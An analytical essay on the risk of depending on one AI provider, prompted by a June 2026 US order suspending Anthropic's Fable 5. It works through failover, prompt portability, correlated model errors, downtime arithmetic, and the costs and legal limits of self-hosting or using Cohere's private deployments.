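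Price seems to be the main reason. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some companies have set defaults that keep staff off the most expensive models. A company that moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 is less exposed to an order like the one in June, but still depends on Anthropic just as much.

Meta and Microsoft have gone further by trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's October article *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reports that Microsoft cut a planned $1 billion in annual spending by about a third, and that the number of Meta employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, fell from about 60,000 to 30,000.

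The suspension doesn't seem to have prompted this shift, because Microsoft started in May, according to Bao Yilong's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*, a Chinese account of the same report. Microsoft wanted to save money and get staff to use its own tools. Meta laid off about a tenth of its 78,000 employees in the spring, which can explain at most about a quarter of the fall in users. The larger reason was Meta's own programming tools, one of which already had more than 30,000 users. Meta is one of the very few companies that could build its own replacement for Claude, yet it still spent over $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, a rate of more than $1 billion a year.

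### How failover works

Failover means switching automatically to another model when the first one stops answering. Suppose an insurer has an assistant that reads a claim, looks up the customer's policy and drafts a reply. If the usual model fails, the insurer's software has to take these steps:

1. Detect the error. The provider normally sends back a numbered code. The code 429 means that the customer has sent too many requests, and codes in the 500s mean a fault on the provider's side. Sometimes nothing comes back, so the software also needs a time limit.
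2. Retry, if there is any point. Many faults clear within seconds, so the software waits a little and tries again, leaving a longer gap each time. If the provider has withdrawn the model, retrying is useless.
3. Pick the next model from a list the insurer has drawn up. The list might start with another model from the same provider and then move to a second provider.
4. Translate the request and its tool definitions. A tool definition tells the model how to ask for something, such as a policy record. Anthropic's API puts the description of a tool's inputs in a field called "input_schema", and OpenAI's calls the same thing "parameters". The software also has to translate the answer back.
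5. Check the answer against the insurer's own tests. The software can check at once that the draft names a real policy. To know whether the second model judges claims well, the insurer has to try it beforehand on old claims whose correct outcome it knows.
6. Log the switch, including the time, the reason and the model that answered. Staff can then find the affected claims if the second model turns out to have made mistakes.

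Software that keeps resending a request after hitting a rate limit, the cap on how much a customer may send, adds to the load. Datadog warns that this can turn a short overload into a lasting failure. In its data, 5% of model calls failed in February 2026, and rate limits caused 60% of those failures. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures.

Something similar could happen between providers. If all of Anthropic's models went down on a working day, many of its customers would send their requests to OpenAI within minutes. That surge could exceed OpenAI's spare capacity and cause the backup to fail too. A customer that had barely used its OpenAI account could also have a usage limit too low for the work it needed to move.

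Switching providers is also risky when an AI agent is halfway through a task. If the insurer's agent has already issued a payment when the first model stops, the second model needs a record of that payment, or it may pay the claim again.

Many companies leave some of this work to a gateway, a service that sits between their software and several providers. Gateways didn't necessarily protect their customers in June. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests for Fable 5 failed when sent through the gateway run by Netlify, a web company. Netlify posted its notice at 8:25 am UTC on 13 June, more than six hours after Fable 5 had gone offline. Another service, LLM Gateway, told customers whose software named Fable 5 to switch to another model themselves, and both replacements it suggested were also Claude models.

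Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, recommended automatic fallbacks on the gateway run by Vercel, a web company, for requests that Fable 5's new safety classifiers blocked. A fallback can keep work going, but a company should decide separately how to handle refusals. It may want to send every request to another provider during an outage, but have a person review any request that the first provider blocked as harmful.

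### What doesn't carry over

A customer can easily translate the format of its requests for another provider, but much else depends on the first provider in ways the customer may not notice until it tries to leave.

Prompts are the most obvious case, because developers adjust them until the model they are testing gives good enough answers, and the prompts end up suited to that model. They can also be long. Standing instructions, including rules and guidance on tools, make up 69% of the text that Datadog's customers send to models.

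Stored context can also make switching providers difficult. The first provider may hold the earlier part of a conversation or a user's uploaded files, and the second provider's model needs access to them. A long case file may fit into one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but not another's. Systems that search a company's documents often store each passage as a list of numbers produced by one model. Another model's numbers aren't comparable, so losing that model can mean processing the whole archive again.

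The insurer also can't send medical details from a claim to OpenAI just because Anthropic is down, because European data-protection law requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on another's behalf. Its lawyers have to arrange that contract beforehand, and the insurer may need to change its agreements with its own clients as well.

### Moving prompts between models

Experiments suggest that moving a prompt usually costs little accuracy, but that it sometimes goes badly wrong.

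*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested how a prompt tuned for one model worked on others, using 400 questions from ANLI, a benchmark on whether one statement follows from another. On average, the other models' accuracy was 1.4% lower than before they got the prompt, and about 90% of their individual answers stayed the same. This understates what a company might lose, because the comparison is with models that had no tuned prompt, and prompts written for them might have raised their scores.

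In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), some models did better with prompts tuned for other models. One borrowed prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. Three more models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, improved significantly with at least one borrowed prompt. A prompt that explains the task well can evidently help models other than the one it was written for, though the gains depended on the model.

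The bad case comes from *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026). The researchers cut down the worked examples in each model's prompt as far as they could while the model still did its task, then ran the shortened prompts on six models. The prompt made for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five other models. The larger Qwen-2.5-72b worked with nearly every model's prompt and averaged 95.4% on the usable ones. A company that trims its prompts to save money should therefore also test the trimmed version on its backup model.

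Earlier studies had found the same unevenness. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises several of them. One measured agreement between models on which prompts work best and found it to be 0.238, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Another found that the best prompt templates don't carry over even between models of the same family.

An AI agent's instructions and stored information must survive a move to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents between three models and measured how often they still complied after coming under pressure. They complied 97.1% of the time on Gemma and 93.8% on GLM, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. Moving between Gemma and DeepSeek changed the rate by 2.5 points, and moving between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference. These shifts are small, but a move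 from Gemma to GLM would more than double the failure rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%, which an insurer handling thousands of claims a day would notice.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) is the most realistic of these studies. It followed a working application called Tursio as its developers moved it between versions of OpenAI's GPT models. The newer versions needed more explicit instructions, and prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The move took considerable work even though the developers had built tests for it and stayed with OpenAI. Experiments on one benchmark probably understate how hard it is to move a product with dozens of prompts.

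This may explain a disagreement about how hard switching is. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) says switching costs between AI providers are minimal and that 43% of Anthropic's customers came from another vendor. Wang and colleagues say switching costs are rising. An employee can move from ChatGPT to Claude in an afternoon, and Ramp's payments data captures such moves. Moving a company's claims system takes much longer. The Pentagon still had up to a third of its AI work on Claude three months after it broke with Anthropic.

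### When both models are wrong

Some companies use a second provider to check the first one's answers, which is different from using it as a backup during an outage. This kind of check can miss mistakes that both models make.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 that rated résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models tended to do this more. A buyer would naturally pick the two most accurate models available, which makes shared errors more likely.

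The study also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have learned very little from their agreement.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude shared some wrong answers that both gave with high confidence. This result is based on only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant, so it adds only a little support to the larger study.

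A company could measure the overlap on its own cases before choosing a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times on a question and compares every run of one with every run of the other, making 25 pairs. It sets aside the pairs in which both are right, then counts how many of the rest contain the same wrong answer. Results differ between models. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which gave five models 500 everyday calculations, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern of answers correlated less with most of the others, at about 0.38 to 0.54.

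A second provider is still just as useful when the first is down. Similar behaviour is then an advantage, because the insurer wants its assistant to work as before. The best model to use as a backup may therefore differ from the best one to use as a checker.

### How much downtime a second provider removes

Suppose a provider is down 0.5% of the time, close to the figure Anthropic reported for its API over the summer. The customer then loses 43.8 hours of service a year.

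If a second provider is also down 0.5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%. That is about 13 minutes a year. If failover works perfectly, adding the second provider removes more than 99% of the downtime.

The catch is the phrase "for unrelated reasons". Two providers might rent computers from the same cloud company, or one might collapse under the other's traffic. Let u be the share of time each provider is down, and let b be the part of that downtime with a common cause. The share of time when both are down is then roughly:

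bu + ((1 − b)u)²

The first term is the shared downtime, which hits both at once. The second is the chance that their separate faults happen to coincide. With u at 0.5%, the results are:

| Downtime with a common cause (b) | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

If shared causes account for just 1% of the downtime, joint downtime triples. At 10%, they account for 4.4 of the 4.6 hours of joint downtime, and separate faults account for about 11 minutes. A third provider exposed to the same shared causes would eliminate only those 11 minutes. A customer in this position would do better to look for a second provider with less in common with the first.

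Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of b for AI providers, so these figures are only illustrations. They also assume that every switch succeeds. If one in ten fails because a prompt doesn't work or an account has expired, the customer loses another 4 hours or so.

A company that divides its work between two providers without failover gets none of this benefit. If the providers fail independently, some part of its work would be down for about 87 hours a year, twice as long as with one provider, though each failure would affect fewer people.

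The suspension lasted eighteen days, or 432 hours, which is almost ten years' worth of ordinary downtime at 0.5%. If there were a 1% chance each year of an order that took away both providers for that long, it would add 4.3 hours a year to the expected joint downtime, about 20 times the 13 minutes that independent faults would cause. Most of the remaining risk would then come from an event that has never happened and whose probability can't be estimated from status pages.

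### Would a second provider have helped in June?

Most customers didn't need a second provider in June, since Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running. Falling back to another model from the same provider is also the easiest failover, because the data-protection approvals and request format stay the same.

Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have helped, because all the cloud companies lost it too. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September came through cloud companies (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). Having access through both Amazon and Google protects a customer only if one of those clouds breaks down.

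If Commerce had named every Claude model, a second American provider would have helped a great deal. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, and OpenAI and Google didn't receive one, so a customer with a tested fallback to GPT-5.5 could have kept working. This is the best argument for using several providers, and it applies equally if a customer's only provider goes bankrupt or drops the customer.

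The protection would fail if officials acted against several companies at once. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answer to the Commerce Department, which could send each of them a letter or write one rule covering all three. Axios reported in June that possible regulation could give companies another reason to keep their AI tools diversified, but diversifying among American providers does little to reduce this risk.

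Foreign customers are more exposed to this than American ones, because providers might be able to keep serving Americans by checking nationality. A company in Paris needs at least one fallback outside the reach of American law, and a Canadian or French provider might not qualify if it runs its models in an American cloud. The company could also run a model on its own machines, though that has other problems.

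Few companies seem to have chosen either. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June only 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in its data used platforms that offer a wide range of models, including open and Chinese ones. Of those, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They may have kept an alternative for emergencies, but payment data can't show whether they had tested one.

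### The gateway can fail too

Failover adds another piece of software that has to work. If every request goes through one gateway and the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, the customer loses 8.8 hours a year, however many providers are behind it. That is 40 times the 13 minutes in the independent case. The total is still much lower than 43.8 hours, but the gateway would cause most of the remaining downtime.

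A gateway is also an attractive target. It usually holds the customer's keys for every provider, and all the prompts and answers pass through it. Someone who broke into it could read confidential claims, run up bills with several providers or quietly alter replies. The insurer can limit the damage by giving each key a low spending cap and keeping an emergency connection to one provider that doesn't depend on the gateway's settings or passwords.

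Outside gateway companies are also subject to government orders. Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended the model for all users "in compliance with the US Government's directive", and that it didn't know if or when access would return. A European company that used an American gateway to reach a European model would still depend on an American company.

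### When is a second provider worth the money?

A backup provider costs more than its subscription, because someone has to write and test a second set of prompts, repeat the tests whenever either model changes, and get the contracts approved. A company may also lose a discount by spending less with its first provider.

Suppose all this costs the insurer $30,000 a year. If 10% of downtime has a cause common to both providers and the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, failover saves about 30 hours a year. The backup pays for itself if an hour without the assistant costs more than about $1,000. An hour's outage surely costs less than that for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday entitlement, but it may cost far more for a system that screens payments for fraud all day.

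Rare, long interruptions strengthen the case for using more than one provider. A 1-in-50 chance each year of losing only the first provider for 18 days adds 8.6 hours to the expected saving and lowers the break-even point to about $770 an hour. The 1 in 50 is a guess, because one order against two models is too little evidence for an estimate. A buyer who thinks such a loss is much less likely should mostly ignore this adjustment.

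Expected hours of downtime are a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive 18 days without the service. It might reasonably pay more than the average loss for protection, as people do for fire insurance. A small software firm built entirely on Claude is in this position, even if a typical hour of downtime costs it very little.

Most companies can start more cheaply by testing a second model from their existing provider, which would have been enough during the June suspension. They can prepare a second provider only for the few systems that need one. Sending that provider a small share of routine work year-round keeps the account active and quickly reveals when a prompt has stopped working. Many companies already pay for a second provider, so the main extra cost is testing.

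Some work can't be done well by another model. After the suspension, the research and advisory firm Gartner advised technology chiefs to separate processes that could move to another model from those that depended on the most advanced abilities. The second kind might have to go back to people. The insurer would therefore need to keep enough claims handlers who still know how to do the job, and count their wages as part of the cost of the backup.

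## Does running a model on one's own machines put the off switch in the customer's hands?

The customer controls the off switch if it keeps its own copy of the weights and runs the model on chips it owns. No provider can then stop the model remotely, and a letter like the one Anthropic received in June wouldn't interrupt it. But companies also use words like "private" and "sovereign" for services they still operate themselves, such as Cohere's Model Vault.

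A customer can lose a model because someone stops it from running or because someone takes away the right to run or supply it. Both happened in June, when Commerce took away Anthropic's right to serve most of the world and Anthropic then stopped the models for everyone. Self-hosting is a strong defence against someone stopping the model, but a weaker one against losing the right to run or supply it.

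| Who controls it? | Downloaded open weights | Closed model in private deployment | Cohere's Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | The customer | The customer | Cohere |
| Updates | The customer, if the developer makes any | The customer, while Cohere supplies them | Cohere |
| The licence | Nobody can withdraw it, under the most permissive licences | Cohere, within the contract | Cohere, within the contract |
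| The chips | The customer or a cloud company | The customer or a cloud company | Cohere and its cloud suppliers |

### Downloaded open weights

Cohere gives away the model that best fits Pelosi's idea of an off switch. On 20 May it released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Command A+ was the first of Cohere's main language models to get this licence; the company had let people download earlier Command models only for non-commercial use. Cohere's *Release Notes* list a speech model under the same licence in March, so Command A+ was not the company's first Apache 2.0 model, although VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* says it was.

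The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable, so Cohere can't withdraw it from someone who already has a copy. The patent permission, however, ends for a user who sues over patents in the software. Other open-weight licences can add conditions, such as limits on very large companies.

The customer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models. The customer then loads them onto its chips with freely available software and points its applications at the new address. After that, the model needs no outside connection. A customer that plans to download the weights only in an emergency has much less protection, because Hugging Face could take them down first.

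On 4 April, Cohere retired Aya Expanse 8B, a small model with public weights, from its API, and requests for it began to fail. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

If the customer rents its chips, the cloud company can still turn them off. But the customer can load the same weights at another cloud company, which wasn't possible with Fable 5 in June.

But no one is obliged to provide the customer with a better version. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, could stop publishing its weights, or the November chip rule could slow its work on the next model. Governments can also make a model illegal to use. If Washington barred American firms from using Kimi, their copies would still work, but the firms could not legally run them.

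### A closed model under licence

A customer must sign a contract before it can run a closed Cohere model on its own machines. According to the setup instructions in Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the customer then gets a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that hold a model and the software to run it. It uses the key to download the containers from an online store run by Replicated, an American software distribution company. Setup usually takes less than a day, according to Cohere's *Private deployments*.

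Cohere explains that the customer can then copy the containers into its own systems and run the model without network access. Cohere's *Single Container on Private Clouds* describes doing this even for air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks and so can't receive a stop command from Cohere.

The contract still binds the customer, who may have to delete the model when the licence ends even though it would still run. Software that never contacts its maker can also have a built-in expiry date, so a careful buyer would ask whether there is one and check by setting the clock forward on a spare machine. The buyer would also ask whether it may keep using the installed version if a dispute arises or a government orders Cohere to stop supplying the model.

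A customer with a private deployment can choose whether to install updates, but it needs a working key and Cohere's cooperation to get them. If it lost both, the installed version would keep running but would stop getting security fixes. For a bank, that would be far better than losing the model on a Friday night, and the bank would have months to arrange a replacement.

### A dedicated model that Cohere runs

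Cohere (2026) introduced Model Vault in January for customers who want some of the benefits of private deployment without running the machines. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, the customer chooses a model, a region and the chips to run it on. The chips serve only that customer, who pays for each by the hour. Cohere handles maintenance, updates and scaling. It also offers other companies' open-weight models this way, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

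Under this arrangement, other customers can't use up the capacity, and by default Cohere keeps no prompts or answers. In the "encrypted" version, neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see them. But a company that can't read a customer's data may still be able to turn off the computer that processes it.

Cohere advertises Model Vault under the heading "Sovereign inference". It lists three things the customer decides: where the data is stored, who can access it and which models to use. The list does not include who can switch the system off. The encrypted version runs only in the United States so far, with Canada and the European Union "coming soon". For now, a Canadian bank that wants Cohere's strongest privacy protection in a vault has to run its model in an American data centre.

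Even a dedicated vault isn't entirely separate from the others. Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview* mentions shared authentication, the system that checks whether a user may log in. If that system failed, it could lock out many customers at once while their chips still worked.

Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), its contract for hosted services, lets the company suspend or revoke access "at any time, for any reason". The reasons it lists include a demand from a regulator. Anthropic's standard terms, by contrast, require a reason for a suspension. Cohere may also change its API without notice, and when the contract ends, it destroys any custom model it has trained on the customer's data.

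The agreement is older than Model Vault, and a vault customer may have negotiated better terms. A customer on the standard terms would have no firmer right to continued service than an Anthropic customer had in June. By Pelosi's test, that customer has only changed which company can turn the service off.

### How much capability does control cost?

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

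The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has been small since the summer. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* said in July that the previous Kimi model had brought open weights closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Willison reports that this put it above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and below Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

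A three-month lag should matter little to most businesses, since they were still spending more on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5 in July. It matters more to a firm that hunts for software flaws or competes on the quality of its AI. An overall index can also hide a large gap on one kind of work, so buyers still need to test the model on their own tasks.

Cohere's models are further behind. Command A+ has open weights but isn't the best open-weight model, so by Raschka's measure it must trail the closed frontier by at least three months. The gap is probably much larger, because Command A+ came out in May and is far smaller than its leading rivals. It has 218 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Willison (2026).

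The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* gives two of its scores:

- On τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of customer support at a phone company, Command A+ scored 85%, up from 37% for the model before it.
- On Terminal-Bench Hard, which sets difficult tasks for an agent working through a computer's command line, it scored 25%, up from 3%.

An insurer could reasonably try Command A+ for answering policyholders' questions, but it shouldn't expect the model to replace Claude for programming. Cohere's later releases have mostly been specialised models, including a small one for programming, one for Arabic speech and one for reading documents.

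Its small size also makes it easier to self-host. Cohere says the model needs as few as two of Nvidia's H100 chips or one newer B200. That is plausible, since 218 billion parameters take up about 109 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits, and two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory. Only 25 billion parameters are active for any one token, which reduces the computation needed.

### When do rented chips beat an API?

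Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. Moonshot's API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each claim uses 30,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the API costs 16 cents a claim, an average of $4 per million tokens.

If the model is the same size as Kimi K3, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Eight B200s have about that much memory, which leaves almost no room for the claims, so the insurer rents sixteen. At an assumed $5 an hour each, sixteen chips cost $80 an hour, or $58,400 for a month of 730 hours.

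The break-even volume is the monthly cost divided by the API price per million tokens. Counting only the chips, it is 58,400 ÷ 4 = 14,600 million tokens a month. The insurer will also need people to run the system, and perhaps a second set of chips in case the first fails.

| What the insurer pays for | Monthly cost | Break-even volume | Claims a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen chips | $58,400 | 14.6 billion tokens | 365,000 |
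| Chips and $20,000 for staff | $78,400 | 19.6 billion tokens | 490,000 |
| Chips, staff and sixteen spare chips | $136,800 | 34.2 billion tokens | 855,000 |

The rent is the least certain number here because it depends on the contract's length and how scarce chips are. In the first two rows, each extra dollar per chip-hour raises the break-even volume by 2.9 billion tokens.

The calculation also assumes that the chips are fast enough. If the insurer does all its work in 176 office hours a month, it has to process about 31,000 tokens a second to get through 19.6 billion. It would have to test sixteen chips on its own claims to find out whether they can do that. Rented chips also usually cost the same overnight, when the office is closed and an API customer would pay nothing.

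An insurer with 50,000 claims a month would pay Moonshot $8,000 a month. Running the model itself, including staff but no spare machines, would cost $70,400 more each month, or about $845,000 more a year. A tested second provider might cost $30,000 a year, so for a business with moderate volumes, self-hosting a model of this size is a very expensive way to protect against losing a provider.

Self-hosting a smaller model, Command A+, breaks even at a lower volume. It runs on two H100s, which cost $4,380 a month at an assumed $3 an hour each. The same money would buy about 1.1 billion tokens from Moonshot, but Moonshot's model is stronger. An API for a model similar in quality to Command A+ should be cheaper, which would raise the break-even volume.

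The insurer can also use open weights as a backup more cheaply, by storing a copy, practising installing it, and renting chips only when its usual provider fails. Renting sixteen B200s for 18 days, the length of the June suspension, would cost about $34,600. The weakness is that other customers of the same provider would want chips on the same day.

The customer also takes on work and legal risk that a provider would otherwise carry. Cohere promises to defend paying customers who use its models through other companies' clouds if someone claims that the output infringes copyright. The terms that Cohere (2026) published for these sales in July exclude claims that result from fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tunes the model on its own material, as Pelosi encouraged people to do with open models, may therefore lose the legal protection he gave as a reason to buy closed ones.

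### How far American law reaches Cohere

US export rules could apply to Cohere's models even though the company is headquartered in Canada. Regardless of where an item is or who owns it, the Export Administration Regulations cover it if it originates in the United States, if it is a foreign product with more than a set share of controlled American content, or, in some cases, if it is a foreign product made directly with American technology. Whether Cohere's closed weights fall into any of these groups depends on how Cohere made them and on how the Commerce Department classifies AI models, which is unsettled.

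Canada usually gets easier treatment than most countries, but Lutnick made no exception for it in his June letter. The rules generally exempt information its owner has published for anyone to download, so Command A+ is probably safer from such an order than Cohere's closed models.

Cohere depends on American suppliers too. Cohere's *Deployment Options Overview* lists Amazon's cloud, and Cohere also sells its document-reading model through Microsoft's. When customers buy a Cohere model through such a company, that company hosts it, and the customer's agreement with Cohere ends if the host stops offering it. The July terms generally limit Cohere's liability to the previous six months' fees or $500, whichever is greater. Choosing a Canadian developer would therefore give these customers little protection if the US government ordered the host to stop offering the model.

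All three arrangements also need chips, and Nvidia sells most of the advanced ones. Installed chips keep working if exports stop, so a customer that owns its chips would feel an export ban slowly, as chips broke or the business outgrew them. A customer that rents could feel it much sooner, because the cloud company might run short of capacity and raise its prices or turn work away.

Cohere's terms of use make the user responsible for complying with export controls and sanctions, according to ConductAtlas. Cohere's hosted-service agreement bars use from a list of places that includes China, Russia and Iran, and Cohere can add another location by notifying the customer. This clause is ordinary for a software company, but if a foreign government pressured Cohere to stop serving a particular country, the contract would allow it.

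I doubt that Commerce would choose Cohere for its next order.

The June order targeted models that officials considered unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that fails three-quarters of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard is unlikely to be targeted for that reason. But Cohere has this protection because its models are behind, and it is raising money to build much stronger ones. It has also signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE, a firm that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, according to a headline on the page for Cohere's *North 2*. If Cohere catches up, its models will be more like the ones that worried officials.

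### Who owns Cohere?

Cohere is still a private company. It aims to raise C$7 billion in its current financing round, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026). The companies of Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, lead the round. The other investors include Bell Ventures, Nvidia and Prosperity7, a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Nvidia, an American company and Cohere's most important chip supplier, is therefore also one of its owners.

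At that valuation, the Canadian government's investment of up to C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of the company. The government says it will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress on its commitments (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). Besides staying Canadian, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in the country and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there by 2030.

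A 4.5% stake wouldn't normally give a shareholder control, but the deal's conditions might add to the government's influence. BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026) reports that venture capitalists were still asking what control mechanisms the deal gives the government. A Canadian hospital may welcome a government shareholder, but a ministry in another country has to consider that Ottawa could have some influence over its supplier, as Washington had over Anthropic. Private deployment reduces that risk too, since Ottawa can't reach an air-gapped machine in Berlin any more easily than Cohere can.

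Cohere plans dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin once it combines with Aleph Alpha. The Berlin headquarters may reassure German buyers, but it would also give a second group of authorities some power over the company.

Cohere has no date to go public. Gomez said last year that a listing could come "soon", but told the *Wall Street Journal* in November that the timing was uncertain, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026). It has focused on acquisitions instead, making four this year, all in Europe.

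### What Cohere gained from the suspension

Cohere competes with Anthropic for business customers, and it benefited when Anthropic's models went offline. Three days after the order, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Bloomberg that the company had received a "huge number of inbounds", meaning enquiries. Riehl reports that the enquiries came from businesses wanting to diversify and from governments, especially outside the United States and China, worried about their own access. Augure, another Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase.

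Pineau gave no number for the enquiries, and they may not have led to sales. Cohere later said its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, and its customer count rose twentyfold to 300. The suspension may have contributed, but the figures cover a whole year and don't separate its effect. They also imply that Cohere had only about 15 customers a year earlier. That is surprisingly few for a company founded in 2019, so Cohere may define "customer" narrowly.

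RBC is one of the 300, so it is less of an outsider to this debate than its report on sovereign AI might suggest. That doesn't make the bank's estimate of the American firms' market share wrong.

Pelosi spoke in Toronto about five weeks before Cohere announced the financing round. Customers' fear of an American off switch helps Cohere sell private deployments and persuade governments and investors that it is worth backing. In his essay of 13 September, Gomez had gone further than Pelosi, calling the large American labs a "cartel" and comparing their proposals for safety standards to the US government's decision in 1975 to recognise only three credit rating agencies, which later gave top ratings to bad mortgage debt. Cohere would have to follow any standards its larger rivals wrote, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object as well as a principled one.

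### Can an interested party be right?

Cohere's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. A customer can easily check the central claim without trusting Pelosi, by disconnecting the computer running the model from the internet and seeing whether the model still answers. The claim also holds for Kimi, Ergo and other open-weight models from which Cohere earns nothing unless the customer pays it to host them.

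His interest is more likely to show in what he left out. In the remarks Dunham quotes, Pelosi doesn't mention the cost of chips and staff, the weaker models, or the clause that lets Cohere suspend its hosted service for any reason. A buyer who heard only the warning might sign up for Cohere's API and think that solved the problem.

Two analyst firms also saw a case for models that customers control. Constellation Research concluded in July that companies might need open models they can own, or might do better to avoid the newest models. Patience (2026), writing for the research firm Futurum in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model*, argued that nobody can revoke a model once its developer has distributed it. He thought the suspension strengthened the case for open weights in regulated industries, in places with strict sovereignty rules and for work that can't stop.

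Both firms have a commercial interest in the question, because they sell advice to technology buyers and makers and do better when buyers feel they need it. Futurum discloses that it works or has worked with many technology companies, including some in Patience's article, though he owns no shares in them. The two firms' agreement with Pelosi lends his view some support, but neither offered data on customers who had switched to open models and fared better.

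Patience warned that many companies can't easily take on the security, maintenance and continuing development that open-weight models require, and he suggested a mixture of open and closed models as an alternative. He didn't think the order had compromised the use of American providers in general.

His statement that a Commerce directive "does not reach" open-weight models is right about copies that customers already have, but less right about future versions. Llama, one of his examples, comes from the American company Meta, and Commerce might try to stop Meta from publishing the next version. If it succeeded, customers would keep the old Llama but fall further behind each month.

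Patience also doubted that changing suppliers would solve the problem. He wrote that if officials applied the June standard consistently, every maker of frontier models would face the same risk, and the answer would have to be better regulation, "not a vendor substitution". That conclusion is awkward for Cohere, which hopes to be the substitute. So is Constellation's suggestion of staying off the newest models, because a customer can follow it without leaving Anthropic.
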